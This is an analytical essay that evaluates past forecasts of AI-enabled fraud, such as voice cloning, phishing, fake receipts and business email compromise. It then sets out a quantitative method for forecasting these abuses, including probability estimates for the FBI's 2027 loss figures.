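Brundage and colleagues were most accurate about mechanisms. They argued that software can do skilled work cheaply and in any quantity, so more people could afford a given attack and more victims would be worth targeting. Software now writes a personalised phishing email for about four cents. They also expected that offenders would no longer need to know the victim's language, and workers in scam compounds later used ChatGPT to get around that barrier. They saw no obvious reason why artificial voices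 could not become indistinguishable from real ones. In October 2024, about 20 months after the five-year forecast period ended, listeners in Lavan's experiment could barely tell voice clones from recordings of real people.

But they gave no amounts or probabilities, and wrote that their scenarios were not "intended to be definitive forecasts". They also made their predictions conditional on nobody developing adequate defences. That is sensible, but it makes the predictions almost impossible to refute, because anyone can credit good defences for a fall in fraud, such as Britain's fall in impersonation losses.

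The London workshop scored each crime on harm, criminal profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. Teams placed the crimes on grids with few places at the extremes and many in the middle. The combined score was

min(achievability + difficulty of stopping, harm + profit)

so a crime had to be both likely and damaging to rank highly. Audio and video impersonation came top and tailored phishing was also in the highest group. Fake reviews written by AI ranked low because delegates expected each campaign to do small, local damage. Since the grids forced a spread, delegates could show which crimes worried them most but not whether any would become common.

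The delegates also thought impersonation for money would be easiest against individuals. Companies account for the largest known cases, but they also have more to steal and investigate their losses more thoroughly, so those cases don't show that individuals are harder to fool. The delegates suspected that changes in people's behaviour might be the only effective defence, and this has held up fairly well, since a phone call or a personal question has often exposed an impostor.

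Gartner's prediction can't be scored without surveying enterprises on the same question. American Banker's 2025 survey comes closest, but it covers only banks and includes deepfakes of every kind. Gartner's announcement also gave no starting figure. If 25% of enterprises already distrusted face checks used on their own in early 2024, a rise to 30% would mean little.

None of the five forecasts included a probability. Prediction platforms, where many people assign probabilities to precisely worded questions, also seem to have no public forecasts of these abuses.

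### Where the 90% came from

Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* traced the figure back from a New York Times article, which had attributed it to "some experts" and linked to Europol. Europol cited a 2020 book on deepfakes by Nina Schick, who had interviewed Victor Riparbelli. He runs Synthesia, a company that makes AI-generated video for businesses, and thought synthetic video might make up as much as 90% of all video in as little as three to five years.

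The forecast originally came from one executive with a product to sell, covered only video, and had a deadline of about 2023 to 2025. By the time it appeared in the Times, it was attributed to several experts and covered all online content. Reason also points out that "up to 90%" is correct for any share between 0 and 90%.

The best measurement covers written articles. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite ran three AI detectors on a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles from a public web archive, published between January 2020 and March 2026. A year after ChatGPT's release, 35.9% of new articles were mostly written by AI, rising to 48% after two years. The share then stayed close to 50% for five quarters and was 49.9% at the start of 2026. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) compared Graphite's earlier results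 with Europol's estimate and found a similar levelling off.

Detection errors probably don't explain the plateau. Graphite ran the detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must be human-written, and they wrongly flagged 1.7% on average. They missed 1.1% of articles that Graphite generated. The correction used earlier for fake reviews, s = (r − F)/(H − F), lowers 49.9% to 49.6%. But Graphite's test articles came straight from a chatbot, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles now mix human and machine writing, which makes any count messy. No comparable count exists for video, the subject of the original guess.

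Graphite suspects that the share of articles written by AI stopped rising because publishers found that such articles do badly in search results. AI had made articles almost free to write, but publishers also needed readers to find them.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's annual report by how much generative AI might help it, then assumed growth rates for each type up to 2027 under slow, medium and fast adoption of AI by criminals. The $40 billion figure appears to come from the medium scenario. The slow scenario gave about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update.

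Deloitte started from losses of $12.3 billion in 2023 and gave a growth rate of 32% a year. At that rate, losses would reach $37 billion by 2027, and reaching $40 billion would take 34% a year. At 34%, losses would have been about $22.2 billion in 2025, compared with the $20.9 billion the FBI reported.

Deloitte's early success shows only that an existing trend continued, with some slowing. Reported losses grew by an average of 35% a year between 2021 and 2023, and a forecast that ignores AI and extends that rate gives $22.6 billion for 2025.

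Deloitte's forecast did worse on which frauds would grow than on total losses. It singled out business email compromise as especially vulnerable to generative AI, because offenders could target many companies at once with the same resources. In its fast scenario, losses to AI-assisted email fraud alone would reach about $11.5 billion by 2027. Losses to business email compromise of every kind were $3.05 billion in 2025, and they would have to nearly double in each of the next two years to reach that figure. About half of the growth in total losses since 2023 came from investment fraud, where cryptocurrency makes it easy to cash out, and about 1% came from business email compromise.

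Losses would now have to grow by 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027. They last grew that fast in 2022, so the chance is perhaps 15%. The slow scenario's $22 billion is almost certainly too low. If the $40 billion is taken to mean only fraud committed with AI, losses would have to grow 45-fold, because the FBI found only $893 million in losses from reports that mentioned AI in 2025.

A later Deloitte forecast covers scams in which victims send the money themselves. It projects that American losses will grow from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028 (about 16% a year), or to $18.2 billion (about 22% a year) if AI-driven fraud outpaces defences. Deloitte estimated the 2024 amount by choosing 20 of the 48 categories that the Federal Trade Commission tracks and adding its own assumptions. Nobody else publishes that total, so only Deloitte can say whether the forecast came true. Forecasting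 an agency's own published total avoids this problem.

### Building a forecast for one abuse

A forecast should start with what limits the abuse. If offenders already have more successful deceptions than they can turn into money, as with stolen bank passwords, the quality of imitation hardly matters and the forecast should follow the supply of accounts that can receive the stolen money. If imitation is the limit, the forecaster needs a curve showing how fast imitation is improving, and there are three obvious candidates.

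Human sensitivity (d′), or how well people can tell fakes from the real thing, is the most direct measure. In the Fraunhofer listening game it fell from 1.21 in 2021 to 0.92 in 2026. A straight line through those values reaches zero around 2042, which is clearly too late, since the best clones in Lavan's experiment had already brought d′ down to 0.10 by 2024. The game's average includes many old systems, so a better forecast would track d′ for the best tool an ordinary offender can afford.

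The second candidate is the cost of an item that passes. If this cost halves every h months, the time until it reaches the harm threshold is

months = h × log₂(current cost ÷ threshold cost)

Suppose an automated scam call costs 80 cents and earns 10 cents on average. The cost has to halve three times before the calls break even, which takes 18 months if it halves every six months and three years if it halves every year. If each call earns 20 cents instead, the calls break even only one halving sooner. A rough guess at the break-even cost is therefore good enough, but the forecaster needs a fairly good estimate of how fast the cost is falling.

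The last possible predictor is the delay between a laboratory demonstration and a tool anyone can use. Brundage and colleagues wrote that other researchers often reproduced new AI methods within days or weeks. Companies were already selling voice imitation in 2018, but the Federal Trade Commission did not warn about cloned voices of relatives until 2023. For receipts, the AI-made share in AppZen's figures rose from zero to 14% within about six months of OpenAI releasing its better image generator. The delay is short when a good enough version arrives inside a product that millions of people already use, so a forecast should count from that release rather than from the first demonstration.

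The forecaster then has to ask how much error the check tolerates. A checker who can't afford to accuse many honest people lets most fakes through even when they are fairly poor. If F is the share of genuine items that the checker wrongly accuses, the share of fakes that pass is

1 − Φ(d′ + z(F))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. The crude fake in this table is invented, and the other values of d′ come from the voice experiments.

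| Fake | d′ | Passes if the checker accuses 1% of genuine items | Passes if the checker accuses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude fake | 2.5 | 43% | 5% |
| Listening game, 2021 | 1.21 | 87% | 36% |
| Listening game, 2026 | 0.92 | 92% | 47% |
| Clones in Lavan's experiment | 0.10 | 99% | 77% |

Better imitation roughly doubles the success rate of fraud against a checker who rarely accuses anyone, and most of the gain comes early. Against a suspicious checker, it raises the rate about 15-fold, and much of the gain comes late. A shop that approves refunds almost without checking should therefore see little change from better fake pictures, while a careful shop may see a large change several years later.

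Offenders don't always steal more money when more of their fakes pass. The number of completed frauds is roughly the number of attempts that pass the check or the number offenders can cash out, whichever is smaller. Suppose offenders make 10,000 attempts against the suspicious checker and have enough accounts to cash out 600 frauds. If they moved from crude fakes to fakes as good as those in the 2026 game, the number that pass would rise from 500 to 4,700, but completed frauds would rise only from 500 to 600.

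The supply of willing offenders also matters, and it is easy to overestimate. At the 1998 U.S. House hearing on counterfeiting, the chairman said that about 40% of American families already owned a computer good enough to make passable banknotes, and that a suitable printer cost as little as $200. Very few of those families printed any. Someone making a false expense claim has a much easier job than a counterfeiter, because the employer pays the claim into the claimant's own account.

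How far an abuse grows depends on how long defenders take to respond. If it doubles every D months and the response takes L months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in the meantime. An abuse that doubles every three months grows 16-fold before a response that takes a year, while one that doubles every year grows by about 19% before a response that takes three months. Redesigning banknotes is an especially slow response, and took the Bank of Canada two years.

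Finally, the forecaster should give a probability and name the published figure that will settle the question. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives it 20% scores 0.64. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster should average less than that over many questions. The forecasts should also score better than a simple rule such as "next year will be like this year", which can be difficult, as Deloitte's comparison with the earlier trend shows.

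### Fitting a curve to receipts and banknotes

New technologies often replace old ones along a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped path on which the new technology's share rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. The odds, meaning the share divided by the remainder, double at regular intervals, so their logarithm plotted over time is a straight line.

In AppZen's data, the AI-made share of fake receipts rose from 14% in September 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. The odds that a fake receipt was AI-made went from 0.14/0.86 = 0.163 to 0.708/0.292 = 2.42. This is a 15-fold rise, or 3.9 doublings in eight months, about one every two months. If that rate continued, the share passed 90% in September 2026 and 95% in November.

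The result depends on a disputed starting figure, since The Star's article gave a share of 30% for the same September.

| | Starting from 14% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the odds to double | 2.1 months | 3.2 months |
| Share the curve implies for March 2025 | 2% | 10% |
| Date it reaches 95% | November 2026 | February 2027 |

AppZen found no AI-made receipts in March 2025, which fits the 14% start better. But a logistic curve can be drawn through any two points, so nothing here tests whether growth is logistic.

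The same calculation is possible for ink-jet counterfeits, for which later figures are available. Ink-jet notes made up 0.5% of the counterfeit money passed in the United States in fiscal 1995 and 19% in fiscal 1997, so the odds doubled about every 4.3 months.

| Fiscal year | Share the curve gives | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 and 1997 | 0.5% and 19% (used for the fit) | 0.5% and 19% |
| 1998, first five months | 48% | 43% |
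| 2001 | 99.8% | 39% |
| 2005 | Almost exactly 100% | 56% |

The early 1998 row is the most worrying. A forecaster who drew the curve in 1997 and checked it a few months later would have found it only five points off, and would probably have trusted it. The curve's overshoot can't be the result of a narrower count, because the 2001 and 2005 shares cover all computer-made notes, and the 2005 share also includes copiers.

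Allowing the curve to level off below 100% would not have helped much. With a ceiling K, the logarithm of s/(K − s) rises in a straight line. Fitting that line to all three early shares gives a ceiling of about 75%, nearly twice the actual share in 2001. If the early 1998 share had been 40% instead of 43%, the estimated ceiling would be about 62%, and if it had been 46%, about 89%. While a share is still climbing steeply, an error of a few points in one figure can shift the estimated ceiling by many more points.

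The curve was much closer for the share of counterfeiting operations that used digital equipment, which was 93% in fiscal 2001. AppZen's 70.8% is also a share of the number of fakes, not of the money claimed. AI-made receipts are for smaller amounts on average than other fakes, so their share of the money could level off earlier.

AI may still take a larger share of fake receipts than digital printers took of counterfeit banknotes. A professional with an offset press made better notes than an amateur with a printer, but a website that fills in receipt templates has no obvious advantage over a chatbot. Online articles are a reason not to rely on that argument, though. A curve through Graphite's figures for one and two years after ChatGPT's release would have put the AI share at about 63% in early 2026, but it was still 50%, even though writing by hand costs far more.

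The curve also doesn't show the number of fakes. If the AI share rises from 70.8% to 95%, there could be almost six times as many fake receipts or no more than before. The next share that AppZen publishes will therefore test the forecast of which tools forgers use, but it won't show whether employers are losing more money.

### Business email compromise in 2027

Impersonation by message or call is the easiest of the four abuses to forecast in a way that anyone can check, because the FBI publishes yearly losses to business email compromise. Fraud using cloned voices is harder to forecast because the FBI counted only roughly $5 million in losses to distress calls in 2025, and one or two large cases could double that total.

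Business email compromise has grown slowly. Companies reported 21,832 cases and about $2.7 billion in losses in 2022, and 24,768 cases and $3.05 billion in 2025. Cases and losses both rose by about 13%, so the average loss stayed at roughly $123,000. Good imitation became much cheaper over those three years, so the main limit on growth was probably the difficulty of cashing out through banks. Finance offices that call back to check payment requests probably helped too.

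If the recent growth of about 4% a year continues, losses will be $3.3 billion in 2027. The central estimate is slightly higher, at $3.4 billion, because live imitation of voices and faces makes it harder to expose an impostor by asking a question. As of 5 December 2026, these probabilities seem reasonable for the FBI's 2027 figure, which should come out around April 2028.

| Reported losses to business email compromise in 2027 | Probability |
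|---|---|
| Below $2.5 billion | 10% |
| $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion | 75% |
| Above $4.5 billion | 15% |

The 15% includes about a 5% chance that losses at least double from 2025, to $6.1 billion or more. The chance of reaching the $11.5 billion in Deloitte's fast scenario is below 1%.

AI-related complaints accounted for 1.0% of these losses in 2025, and there is perhaps a 65% chance that they will account for more than 3% in 2027. Victims and investigators are becoming quicker to mention AI. A single large case would also be enough to push the share past 3%, since one gang that US prosecutors charged in November 2026 allegedly stole $129 million. If the AI share triples while total losses hardly change, offenders have most likely changed tools or victims have noticed AI more often.

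These are judgements, and the range is wide because several things could upset the forecast. Deloitte's later forecast mentions the spread of payments that arrive within seconds, which leaves banks less time to freeze stolen money. If companies also began paying suppliers in cryptocurrency, the main limit on this fraud would weaken, and 15% would be too low. If American banks adopted the British check that the payee's name matches the account, losses would fall. The FBI could also change how it sorts complaints, as it seems to have done with phishing. In that case the forecast should be scored on the old definition if the FBI publishes enough detail, and dropped if it doesn't.

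The 2026 figure, due around April 2027, will allow an early revision of this forecast. If the total is above $3.8 billion, it will have grown by at least 25% in one year, and the chance of passing $4.5 billion in 2027 should rise to about 40%.

### Figures worth collecting early

Most of the uncertainty in these forecasts comes from missing data, much of which would be easy to collect. A company that checks receipts could run its newest detector on receipts it stored years ago. If the detector finds fakes that the company's earlier software missed, part of the apparent growth comes from better detection. Graphite's use of articles from before ChatGPT suggests a related test. A detector that flags a receipt from 2019 as AI-generated must be wrong, so running it on receipts from that year would show how often it wrongly flags receipts from honest employees.

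Companies could also check a random sample of items they have already approved, using card records or a call to the supplier instead of judging by appearance. If a sample of n items contains no fakes, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3/n of all approved items are fake. A clean sample of 1,000 receipts rules out a rate above about 0.3%, but ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 receipts. Sampling is most useful for claims large enough to justify the work.

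Researchers should repeat the same listening test every year, using the same real voice clips and the best clones available for a few dollars. The Fraunhofer researchers have released their 35,532 judgements with a label for each speech system, so others can already calculate how well people detect fakes from any one system. Keeping the real clips fixed would show whether scores changed because the fakes improved or because listeners became more suspicious, which the comparison between 2021 and 2026 could not do cleanly.

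The FBI's count of complaints involving AI would be far more useful if investigators examined a random sample of a few hundred complaints in detail to estimate how often victims fail to notice AI and how often they wrongly blame it. Agencies could also publish the number of failed attempts alongside losses. If better imitation is fooling more people, the share of attempts that succeed should rise before total losses do. If losses rise while that share stays the same, that points to more attempts or to stolen money becoming easier to cash out.

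Prices in criminal markets could be the earliest warning that a fraud will grow. When software replaces hired callers, callers' pay should fall. If the software also brings in more victims, fraudsters should need more bank accounts to receive the stolen money and bid up the price of those accounts. If callers' pay falls and account prices stay the same, offenders are probably only saving on labour. Asking prices on forums are poor evidence, as Florêncio and Herley warned about stolen passwords, so the best sources would be payment records seized by police.
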